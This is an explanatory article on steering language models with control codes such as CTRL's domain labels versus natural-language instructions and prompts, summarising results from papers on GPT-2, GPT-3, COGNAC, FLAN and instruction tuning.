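# Control codes and natural-language instructions for steering language models, and the role of training data

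## What does it mean to steer a language model by what comes before the text?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Steering it means changing what it writes by changing the text it continues, without changing the numbers inside the model. Two common ways to do this are control codes and natural-language instructions. A control code is a fixed label, placed before or within a text, that the model learned in training to associate with a domain, style, quality or task. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a large model around such labels in *CTRL*. A natural-language instruction describes in ordinary words what the model should write or do, as in "Write an angry review of a restaurant".

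A common view is that natural-language instructions often work better than control codes because models learn mostly from prose. This view combines three claims that need separate evidence, since each could be true without the next: the wording of a request matters, natural language often works better, and the make-up of the training data is the reason.

### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows this with a toy example that has a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one of these words at random according to its probability, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

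A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title can take 27 tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of numbers (often 768 or 1,024). Tokens with related meanings end up with similar embeddings, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried". The embedding of a token newly added to the vocabulary is typically random at first and becomes useful only through training.

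The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $x_{<i}$ standing for all the tokens before the $i$-th,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Now put something in front, and call it $c$. Every prediction then depends on $c$ as well:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

Since $c$ appears in every factor, it can affect every token. Keskar and colleagues show this with the opening words "A knife", which their model continued as a horror story under one code and as a product review under another.

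The formula applies equally to codes and sentences. Both enter as tokens, turn into embeddings and shift the probabilities. The same quantity can be written as $p(x \mid c) = p(c, x)/p(c)$, the probability of the prefix and the text together divided by the probability of the prefix alone. A prefix therefore favors a text to the extent that the model assigns the text a higher probability after the prefix than without it. Those probabilities depend on training, so the formula guarantees only that $c$ *can* change the output. Whether the output changes in the direction the user wanted has to be tested.

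### Where the associations come from

Most of a model's associations come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text, and continuing a request is often different from carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early example in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since one exercise on a page is often followed by another.

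Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each described by a natural-language instruction and paired with a good response. The model learns to predict the tokens of the response given the instruction. Current assistants then learn from people's preferences between answers and from problems with checkable solutions. Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes from the start, while other researchers add them in fine-tuning. In either case, training ends before the user writes a prompt. A prompt is whatever text the user supplies. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects the output only while it is in the model's context.

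Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the inverse of the probability of the text, scaled for length:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = p(x)^{-1/n}.$$

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, calculates perplexity for a language with three words, red, blue and green. The test text is "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of 1/3, so the text has probability $(1/3)^5$ and perplexity 3, the same as choosing at random among three options. Model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, so the text has probability $0.8^4 \times 0.1 = 0.04096$ and perplexity 1.89. Lower perplexity means that a text is more familiar to the model, not that it is better written. Under model B, the more repetitive text "red red red red red" has a perplexity of only 1.25. Perplexities from two models are comparable only if both models split text into tokens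 in the same way. Researchers use perplexity as a rough check on the fluency of a model's output and to measure how familiar a prompt's wording is.

### One request in five forms

Suppose the user wants a negative restaurant review. The prefix $c$ could take any of these forms:

| Form | Example | What connects it to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary new token | "K7", one item added to the vocabulary | Only the training that placed K7 before such reviews |
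| Readable label | Reviews Rating: 1.0 | Training with the label, and possibly what the model learned from the words elsewhere |
| Web address | A page on a restaurant-review site with "one-star" in its path | Training on documents with their addresses in front |
| Fill-in template | Restaurant: Luigi's. Stars: 1 out of 5. Review: | The many pages laid out in this way |
| Full sentence | Write a very negative review of a restaurant. | Ordinary use of the words, and instruction tuning if the model had any |

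The top of the table fits the strictest definition of a control code. *FAST* (2022), a paper on making such codes more reliable, describes them as tokens in one-to-one correspondence with attributes such as "short" and "long". A web address fits this definition less well because, although it is hardly prose, it has parts that a user can recombine into an address that never existed, and the model still produces a fitting text.

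Readable labels also rely on ordinary English. To get negative film reviews, *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (2022) used the CTRL model with the label "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 1.0". Neither part specifies films, so the paper also started each review with a phrase such as "The film" or "This movie" to steer the model toward that topic.

The border between code and instruction is a matter of degree, and researchers draw it in different places. *ZeroGen* (2022), which also asked for film reviews of a given sentiment, classed "Positive Movie Review:" as a control code, "Task: Write a review for a good movie. Review:" as a control code with a task description, and "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" as natural language. Many readers would call the second prompt an instruction, and the paper's results do not settle how to class it. When a model classified reviews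 directly, the second prompt scored 54.2 and 53.5 on two test sets, close to the plain control code (60.4 and 52.8). When the model instead wrote reviews to serve as training data, the second prompt scored 83.4 and 78.9, much closer to the natural-language prompt (81.8 and 86.2).

The distinction between control codes and natural-language instructions combines two properties. One is how much of a prefix's effect comes from the ordinary usage of its words rather than from training devoted to that prefix. The other is whether users can request something that nobody listed in advance. These properties usually go together, but they don't have to. If a developer fine-tunes a model with the identical sentence, "Write a negative review", in front of every negative review, the model can fit this data by learning only that this string precedes negative reviews. The sentence is then in effect a control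 code, even though it is written in English.

Zhang, Glass and He (2022) designed their experiment in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* to address this worry. They wrote a small grammar, a set of rewriting rules that turns one request into many differently worded commands, for example by changing "business" to "commerce" or "very negative" to "terrible". They then tested models on twenty hand-written phrasings that had not appeared in training. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, a model trained on twenty fixed sentence patterns produced the requested sentiment 38.9% of the time. Doubling the number of patterns to forty raised this only to 39.8%, while training on the grammar's varied commands raised it to 44.3%.

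### Senses of "works better"

Reliability can be measured in several ways, and whether codes or instructions do better depends on the measure. Another part of the work of Zhang and colleagues shows this most clearly, because it changes little besides the prefix. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a base model from 2019, on news stories and Yelp reviews. One version received each attribute as a new token with a random starting embedding, and the other received it as an English command. Because the model is so small and old, the figures are a poor guide to how well a current assistant obeys, but they are useful for seeing how results differ between measures.

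Control accuracy on known requests is the share of outputs that have a property the model was trained to produce, as judged here by a separate classifier. Neither commands nor codes were better overall on this measure, since the gaps were small and went in both directions. Commands were more accurate for news topics (93.3% to 90.7%), while codes were more accurate for the five levels of sentiment on Yelp (64.4% to 63.7%). When the request combined sentiment and length, codes led by 59.0% to 54.7%, but commands led by 61.2% to 57.4% on the equivalent news test.

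A classifier that checks for the requested property will miss a text that has too much of it, and it will miss changes that nobody requested. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) calls the first problem miscalibration and the second side effects. One of its test cases is reading difficulty and formality, which tend to change together, so a request about one easily affects the other. Moving from an 8-billion-parameter to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (Meta's openly released family) cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but the overall steering error did not improve because the side effects remained.

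Coverage is how well a method handles requests that were absent from the training that taught the model to obey. A user of a control-code model cannot request a topic that has no code without retraining the model, but a user can name any topic in a natural-language instruction. Zhang and colleagues withheld one of four news topics at a time from training, then requested it by instruction. The model complied in 22.2% of cases, compared with 96.7% for topics it had trained on and 0.9% for a model with no control. Training on additional news collections with other topics raised compliance on the withheld topics to 44.8%. Instructions therefore let users request topics that have no code, but they are not reliable for those topics, since the model still failed to comply more than half the time.

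A model may handle "sports" and "short" separately but still fail to write a short sports story if it never saw the two together in training. The command version lost very little on such unseen pairs, scoring 59.3% on news compared with 61.2% after full training. The researchers didn't run this test on a version that used codes, so the result doesn't show whether sentences are better for combining requests. Codes with one token per attribute can also be placed side by side.

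On known requests, control codes and natural-language commands produced similarly fluent text, as measured by perplexity under a separate scoring model. Perplexity was 11.4 for codes and 12.1 for commands on news, and about 10.4 for both on Yelp. When the command named a withheld topic, perplexity rose to 14.8, compared with 11.6 for familiar topics in the same experiment. A prefix can thus extend what a model will attempt while making the text worse, so recent evaluations score fluency separately. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a test suite for steering methods, rates whether a method hit its target separately from any damage to language quality, general ability and safety. It also scores how well the method generalizes and how much it depends on data.

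The last sense concerns the user. Codes require the user to know the list, which may be long, but once the user has picked a code, its wording is fixed. Instructions require no list, but the user has to find a wording that works. The Yelp model produced the right sentiment 63.7% of the time with commands from its training grammar, while the same kind of model did so 44.3% of the time when the commands were phrased in new ways. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

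## How do control codes work, and what did the CTRL model show?

Labels that steer a model's output were already common in machine translation before CTRL. Google supported more than 100 languages in 2016, and training a separate model for each ordered pair would have required about 10,000 models. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) instead trained one model on many language pairs, changing only the data. They began each source sentence with an artificial token for the target language, such as `<2es>` for Spanish. A model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could also produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish, a pair absent from its training data.

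Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, labelled text by subject area, because a word like "administer" needs one French translation in a medical text and another in a political one. Adding a single tag, chosen so that it could not be confused with a real word, to the end of each sentence gave mixed results. Attaching the label to every word improved translation in all six subject areas, by 0.26 to 0.92 points of BLEU (a 100-point score for overlap with a human translation). A wrong label could lower the score by much more. Computing texts lost 10 to 14 points under any other label, though news lost only 0.81 under the parliamentary label, since the two kinds of text are similar.

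Other researchers conditioned a model on facts about the text it was to write. Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015), in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, trained a network on beer reviews and supplied the star rating, the beer or the reviewer's identity along with every character. Supplying the reviewer's identity cut mean perplexity on new reviews from 4.23 to 2.26. Supplying only the beer raised the mean to 4.48 and lowered the median slightly, from 2.22 to 2.17. The network could also write convincing reviews for pairs of reviewer and beer that had never occurred in training. For film reviews, *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017) reports that a model with labels for style and content had lower perplexity than a model without labels or models trained on subsets of the data.

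*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTRL's closest forerunner, a news generator called Grover, in May 2019, four months before CTRL. Grover treats an article as five fields: the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Supplying the first four lowered the perplexity of the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points. During training, the researchers left out individual fields at random 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so Grover also learned to write without metadata.

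### How Salesforce trained CTRL

Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce applied the same idea to general text with CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, Salesforce presented it as the largest language model publicly released up to then. CTRL is long obsolete as a text generator, but it is of historical interest because it shows what happens when every piece of a model's training text carries a code.

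The 140 GB of training data included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, a large collection of web pages, translated sentences, question-and-answer pairs and posts from 45 Reddit forums. Nobody had to label these texts by hand, because the code recorded each text's source. Amazon reviews got the code "Reviews", and posts from a forum for scary stories got "Horror".

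Keskar and colleagues treated the data as one long stream of tokens and cut it into sequences of 256 tokens (512 in a second version). They put the domain code at the start of every sequence, so even a passage from the middle of a novel began with "Books". Other codes stayed where they occurred in the stream, usually at the start of a document. A review opened with "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, a Reddit post had "Title:" and "Text:", and a web page began with its address.

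Training then minimized the usual prediction loss, with the code among the things each prediction depends on. For training sequences $x^k$ with codes $c^k$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta\left(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Nothing in this formula tells the model to obey the code. The code comes to matter because it makes the next token easier to predict.

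Suppose half the training text is reviews and half is horror stories, and "is" follows "A knife" in 50% of reviews but only 10% of horror stories. Without a code, the best possible prediction is 30% every time, which gives an average loss of 0.61 for predicting whether "is" comes next. With a code, the model can predict 50% for reviews and 10% for horror stories, which lowers the average loss to 0.51. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss in this way wherever the code helps predict the next word. If "is" were equally common after "A knife" in both domains, the code would not improve the prediction and would have no effect on that word. A control code can therefore steer only features of a text that differed between codes in the training data.

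CTRL has no neutral setting like Grover's, because every training sequence began with a domain code. In the software's instructions, Keskar and colleagues advise users who get nonsense to check that their first token is a valid code. For users with no preference, they recommend "Links", the code for general web pages.

### One prompt, several texts

Keskar and colleagues also ran prompts other than "A knife" under more than one code. For "My neighbor is", CTRL wrote a complaint about a jerk and a plea for advice under "Relationships", while under "Legal" it wrote that the neighbor was threatening to sue over the use of a swimming pool. For "Anarchism is", it wrote an encyclopedia entry under "Wikipedia" and an old-fashioned political tract under "Books", defending anarchism as the only practical form of socialism. The code changed the genre, the opinions and the line breaks, which under "Books"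 fell where they would on a printed page.

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because CTRL normally picks the most probable next token after penalizing tokens it has already used. The same prompt and code therefore produce the same text each time.

A secondary code narrows the output further. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product that leaves curls soft, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. In both examples CTRL finished one review, wrote the same rating again and started another. When the prompt was "Reviews A knife", with no rating, CTRL wrote a favorable sentence and then added "Rating: 4.0". The model thus also predicts ratings as text, so a rating can follow from a review as well as lead to one.

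Web addresses gave users the finest control. Keskar and colleagues invented addresses that looked like those in the training data but led to no real page:

| Invented address | What CTRL wrote |
|---|---|
| CNN, 20 September 2007, "us-president-meets-british-pm" | George W. Bush meets Tony Blair |
| The same, dated 2014 | Barack Obama meets David Cameron |
| The same, dated 2018 | Donald Trump meets Theresa May |
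| CNN, 20 September 2018, "star-spotted" | Astronomers find an extremely rare object |
| An entertainment news site, same date and words | The actor Winona Ryder is seen in Manhattan |

CTRL had not been trained on a code for "a meeting between leaders in 2014", but it had learned how the parts of a web address relate to the text that follows, so it could use those parts in new combinations. This makes addresses much less restrictive than a list of fifty labels. Researchers later returned to addresses, and to quality tags, when pretraining newer models.

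The address set the period and topic of the text but did not make it accurate. Blair had left office three months before the date in the first address. The 2018 article wrongly described leaving the European Union as Trump's decision.

### Where codes met plain language

A few of CTRL's codes stood for tasks, and these already relied on ordinary language. To get an answer, the user typed "Questions", then "Q:" and a question in plain English, and CTRL continued with "A:" and an answer. To translate, the user typed "Translation", then "English:" and the sentence, then "French:" or "German:". The code selected the task and a template laid out its parts, but the user wrote the content in plain language because no list of codes could contain every question. The user also gave the target language by its English name, whereas Johnson and colleagues had needed an artificial token. Keskar and colleagues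 noted that some earlier work had controlled models through natural language and other work through an explicit set of codes, and they described CTRL as an attempt to balance the two.

The CTRL researchers also mixed codes from different sources, and each code contributed something different from its training data. In one test, they began with "Diet", the code for a forum about low-carbohydrate eating, and followed it with the translation template and an English phrase about losing 10 kilograms. CTRL gave the German, then went on alternating English and German sentences about the achievement and the people who had helped. These sentences formed a connected text, unlike those produced under the "Translation" code, because the diet forum had posts several lines long while the translation data consisted of single sentences in shuffled order.

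The word "Translation" never appears in this mixture. Only the template, with its readable "English:" and "German:" labels, carried over to the diet forum. The example is therefore better evidence that a familiar layout can work outside the domain where the model learned it than that two domain codes can be combined. In a second test, "Politics" followed by a French opening produced a French forum post about the United States, although the researchers had found nothing of this kind in the training data. They gave these two mixtures as examples and did not measure how often mixing succeeds.

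### Running the model in reverse

Because each code stands for a known part of the training data, CTRL can also start from a text and rank the codes that fit it. Keskar and colleagues called this source attribution. It uses Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a text given a code into the probability of a code given a text:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\,p(c')} \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c).$$

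Here $p(c)$ is the prior, each code's probability before the text is considered. Lipton and colleagues had done the same with their beer reviews. Without extra training, their network identified the right author out of nearly 1,000 for 91.9% of reviews, about as well as a conventional classifier built for the purpose (91.3%).

The software instructions by Keskar and colleagues include real figures for the sentence "I love God". Its perplexity was 55.7 under "Christianity", 116.8 under "Atheism" and 133.6 under "Confessions", the three best codes. The probability of a text of $n$ tokens is its perplexity raised to the power $-n$. If the sentence is three tokens long and these three codes are the only candidates, the calculation runs as follows:

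| Code | $p(x \mid c)$ | $p(c \mid x)$ with equal priors | $p(c \mid x)$ if "Atheism" has ten times the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 0.00000580 | 84.7% | 46.4% |
| Atheism | 0.00000063 | 9.2% | 50.2% |
| Confessions | 0.00000042 | 6.1% | 3.4% |

The last column is hypothetical and shows why the choice of prior matters. Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same prior because they found that the obvious choice, each domain's share of the training data, favored the largest domains too heavily.

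The power $-n$ also means that small differences in perplexity have a larger effect in longer texts. "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" had a perplexity of 21.2 under "Legal" and 24.6 under "Finance". Over eight tokens, that gap makes "Legal" more than three times as probable as "Finance".

The rankings are easy to misread. "Global warming is a lie." was closest to a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was closest to a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A sentence with no full stop may be the start of something longer, such as a question about a claim someone has heard. The formula measures only how well a text fits each code, although Salesforce told the public that the method identifies the data most likely to have influenced the model. It cannot trace a sentence to the documents the model learned it from, and it always ranks some code first, even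 for a text unlike anything in the training data.

### A fixed list

Training fixes the set of codes, so a user who wants something else has to find a near match, if one exists. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) faced this limit in *Plug and Play Language Models* when they compared CTRL with their own method, which steers GPT-2 by adjusting its internal activity toward a list of words the user supplies. They could match only five of their seven topics to a CTRL code. For each match, they generated 20 texts from neutral openings and asked people whether the texts were on topic.

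| Topic wanted | Closest CTRL code | Texts on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christianity | 100% |
| Politics | Politics | 50% |
| Science | Science | 40% |
| Computers | Technologies | 35% |
| Legal | Legal | 25% |
| Military | None | – |
| Space | None | – |

This is a useful check on the examples that Keskar and colleagues chose, since their paper reports no success rates. CTRL averaged 50% across the five topics, compared with 56% for the word-list method. For sentiment, where the rating codes fit the request exactly, CTRL scored 76.7% and the word-list method 70.0%. The samples were small (30 texts for sentiment), so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. The differences between topics are more informative. The "Legal" code matched its topic by name but scored worst, possibly because it stood for posts on a legal-advice forum, and raters may not have considered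 an everyday story about a neighbor a legal text.

A code's name can mislead, because the code's meaning comes from the training data it labels. In CTRL's list, "Alone" stands for a forum of people who do not want children, "Saving" for one about frugal living, and "Norman" for stories about the life of a man called Norman. "Confession" and "Confessions" stand for two different forums. Users could not guess these meanings from the names and would have to look them up.

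Adding a control code requires more training and often a new dataset. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained CTRL to write one-sentence arguments on a chosen topic, side and aspect, using codes such as "Nuclear Energy CON cancer". Eight crowdworkers first marked the aspects in each of about 5,000 arguments, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels. They then collected up to 1.5 million documents per topic from each of two sources, for eight topics, and sorted the sentences automatically. Fine-tuning CTRL on 1.6 million of these sentences took about five days on one graphics processor. The resulting model could argue about the eight topics, but adding a ninth would have required more data collection and training.

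The first argument their model wrote after a code was often a very short phrase, because the model continued the words of the code as if they were the beginning of a sentence. Even after fine-tuning on more than a million labeled sentences, it still partly treated a code made of English words as ordinary English text. Adding a period or colon after the code solved the problem.

For *PatentTransformer-2*, Lee and Hsiang (2020) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on US patents, using tags to mark titles, abstracts and claims, and other tags to specify which of these to generate from another. An inventor can start with a few words, generate a title, and then generate an abstract from the title and claims from the abstract. A short, fixed list of tags is not a serious limitation here, because patents always have the same few parts.

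The list of codes is a more serious problem for general writing. Zandie and Mahoor (2021), in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, credited models like CTRL with stable training and high-quality text. But they objected that someone has to build a dataset containing every desired feature, and that the model is then restricted to the codes in that dataset. They added that fine-tuning lowers the cost but doesn't remove the restriction.

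## How can a plain description of a task steer a model that was never taught any codes?

CTRL's users could request only what its codes covered. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in the same year, had no codes. Users could still steer it toward particular tasks, because the ordinary web pages it was trained on often contain phrases that signal what kind of text comes next.

### Tasks hidden in web pages

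In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages. They reasoned that a program that can do many tasks must predict an output from both an input and a task, $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and that ordinary text can express the task, the input and the output. Bryan McCann, later a co-author of CTRL, had already helped train a model on sequences made up of an instruction such as "translate to french", an English text and its French version.

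Some web pages happen to contain a plain description of a task alongside an example of it. One page in GPT-2's training data quotes a politician's post in French, adds "which translates as", and gives the English. To predict the English words after that phrase, a model has to translate the French. The usual training loss therefore rewards translation, although nobody set it as a task.

To get summaries from GPT-2, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and internet users write it before a short version of a long post. The researchers kept the first three sentences GPT-2 wrote and scored them with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

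| Summary | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best trained system at the time | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the hint | 15.03 |

The hint raised GPT-2's score by 6.4 points, which is good evidence that it steered the model. The results don't show much skill at summarizing, since GPT-2 barely outscored three random sentences and often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash.

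"TL;DR:" is close to a control code, except that it got its meaning from the habits of internet users. Developers didn't add it to the data, and they didn't need to know it was there.

To get GPT-2 to translate, the researchers showed it several pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence" and left the last pair unfinished. It scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English, where the best system trained without paired texts had scored 33.5. It was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data and only about 10 MB of French remained.

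### Descriptions and examples in GPT-3

Like GPT-2, GPT-3 was trained without control codes, but it had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it with three kinds of prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100.

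| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Examples raised GPT-3's score only a little on TriviaQA but almost tripled it on WebQuestions, perhaps because the style of its questions or answers was unlike GPT-3's training data.

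Examples can show a model what form an answer should take, as they did on LAMBADA. The task is to supply the final word of a passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate that the next word is the last. GPT-2's wrong answers were mostly reasonable continuations that could not have ended the sentence, and its developers had to filter out such words. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as a series of fill-in-the-blank exercises, and the examples indicated that the answer should be exactly one word. However, a single example produced worse results than none, and the same format lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by almost 20 points.

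### A prompt as the beginning of a document

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in GPT-3's prompt told it which task to do rather than teaching it the task, at least for tasks like translation. Ten sentence pairs are too few to learn French from, so the knowledge must already be in the weights, and the prompt only has to locate it.

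From this they derived a rule for writing prompts. GPT-3 learned to predict text that people wrote, so a good prompt is the beginning of a document that a person would naturally continue with the wanted answer. They added that the model predicts how *any* writer might continue the document, including writers with quite different purposes. A prompt should therefore fit the desired continuation and rule out the others.

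The prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence is a poor way to get a translation from GPT-3. The most common failure was another sentence in French, which is a reasonable continuation if the French passage is longer than one sentence. At other times GPT-3 produced blanks or underscores, like those on a student worksheet. Putting the French sentence in quotation marks helps, and so does asking for a translation of "this French sentence", but neither rules out a longer French passage.

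Reynolds and McDonell preferred prompts that leave the model few plausible continuations besides the intended one. One prompt consisted of the label "French:", the French sentence, and the label "English:". Another introduced the French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They tested both on two smaller versions of GPT-3 and measured translation quality in BLEU.

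| Prompt | Babbage | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Two labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Two labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Two labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the larger model, a prompt with two labels and no examples did better than OpenAI's wording with ten examples. Adding one example to the labels made both models do worse, because GPT-3 tended to continue the example as if it were a story and carry its content into the answer.

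This was one task on two models, so it can't establish a general rule, but it does show that wording matters a great deal. It is weaker support for the claim that natural language works better than control codes, because the two-label prompt did about as well as the full sentence and is almost the same template that CTRL used for translation. The successful prompts all left only one sensible way to continue.

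### How base models fail

A description is harder to obey when it conflicts with the rest of the prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, built the COGNAC benchmark around such conflicts. Each prompt names a topic, gives three example sentences about it, and names a sub-topic to avoid. One request is for sentences about motor vehicles that do not mention cars.

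The topics come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and Wikidata, a database of facts about people and other things. A program checks each output against lists from these databases and passes it if it mentions something on the topic's list and nothing on the forbidden list. The test uses 29 differently worded templates, so a model can't succeed by handling only one phrasing well.

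| Model | WordNet: passed | WordNet: on topic | WordNet: broke the rule | Wikidata: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12.0% | 86.8% | 74.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 | 22.4% | 57.0% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| InstructGPT | 49.0% | 82.6% | 33.6% | 41.9% |

GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 are base models, while InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. Among on-topic outputs, 86% of GPT-2 XL's broke the prohibition, compared with 61% of GPT-3's and 41% of InstructGPT's. When off-topic outputs are also counted, GPT-3 seems to comply about as often as InstructGPT, because its outputs were often off topic and so had less occasion to break the prohibition.

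In a typical failure, the prompt began with a request for examples of British citizens. It listed two prime ministers, David Lloyd George and Herbert Henry Asquith, and the comedian Peter Cook, followed by an instruction to name more people "but avoid mentioning any politician". GPT-3 continued with Viscount Melbourne, another prime minister. Reynolds and McDonell's account would predict this answer, because Melbourne is a very natural next entry in that list.

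Chen and colleagues made COGNAC deliberately hard. For the Wikidata prompts, they forbade whatever GPT-2 XL was most likely to write. The program marks a correct answer wrong if the person or thing is missing from the database, so the scores are somewhat too low.

The main problem was that the instruction alone didn't make GPT-2 XL use what it knew, since the model could name many of the things it was supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues had it list examples of the topic and of the forbidden sub-topic, then trained a small add-on to produce such lists from the full prompt. Raising the probability of words on the topic list and lowering it for words on the forbidden list increased the model's WordNet score from 12.0% to 32.4%.

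Control codes did not solve the problem either. A model fine-tuned in the style of CTRL, with the topic and the forbidden sub-topic as codes, passed 10.2% of the WordNet prompts and 9.6% of the Wikidata prompts in a development set.

### What instruction tuning adds

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 came from further training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple form of instruction tuning that turned a base model with 137 billion weights into FLAN.

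"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" used 62 existing datasets, such as collections of translations or of film reviews labeled by sentiment, and sorted them into twelve types of task. Each dataset had ten templates that described the task in words. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset could also yield requests to write a review. Each training example used one of these templates, chosen at random.

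Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of task that they had left out of its fine-tuning. To test translation, for instance, they trained a version without any translation datasets and then asked it to translate. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger. FLAN did better on unseen types of task as they added more types to the training, and substantially worse when they trained it with dataset names instead of instructions.

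Instruction tuning helped little where the prompt already made the task obvious. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up these models' capacity. Much smaller models now follow many instructions well, so that limit reflects the models and methods of 2021.

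### How much the base model already knew

FLAN's success on unseen tasks could mean that instruction tuning teaches a general skill of following instructions, or that it brings out a skill the base model already had. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good answers without the instructions. The model could learn from this data what an answer looks like, but not which answer belongs to which instruction.

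A model trained only on answers, without their instructions, still followed instructions. Another language model compared its responses with those of a Llama-2-7B trained on the same answers paired with their instructions. The answers-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4%.

A plain description seems to work because base models already connect instructions with suitable answers. Given an instruction, the base Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases. The figure was 77.4% after instruction tuning, so tuning did not improve this ability. Base models don't show it because they assign a higher probability to other continuations than to any answer.

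A made-up example shows how answers-only training could fix this. Suppose a base model reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", and suppose there are only three possible continuations. Training on answers makes everything that looks like an answer 1,000 times more probable relative to the rest:

| Continuation | Base model | After training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another request, such as one for a cake recipe | 97.8% | 4.3% |
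| A tiramisu recipe | 2.0% | 87.0% |
| A good answer to a question about tides | 0.2% | 8.7% |

The training in this example contains no information about tiramisu. The recipe was already ten times as probable as the answer about tides, and it becomes the most probable response once the competing request is ruled out.

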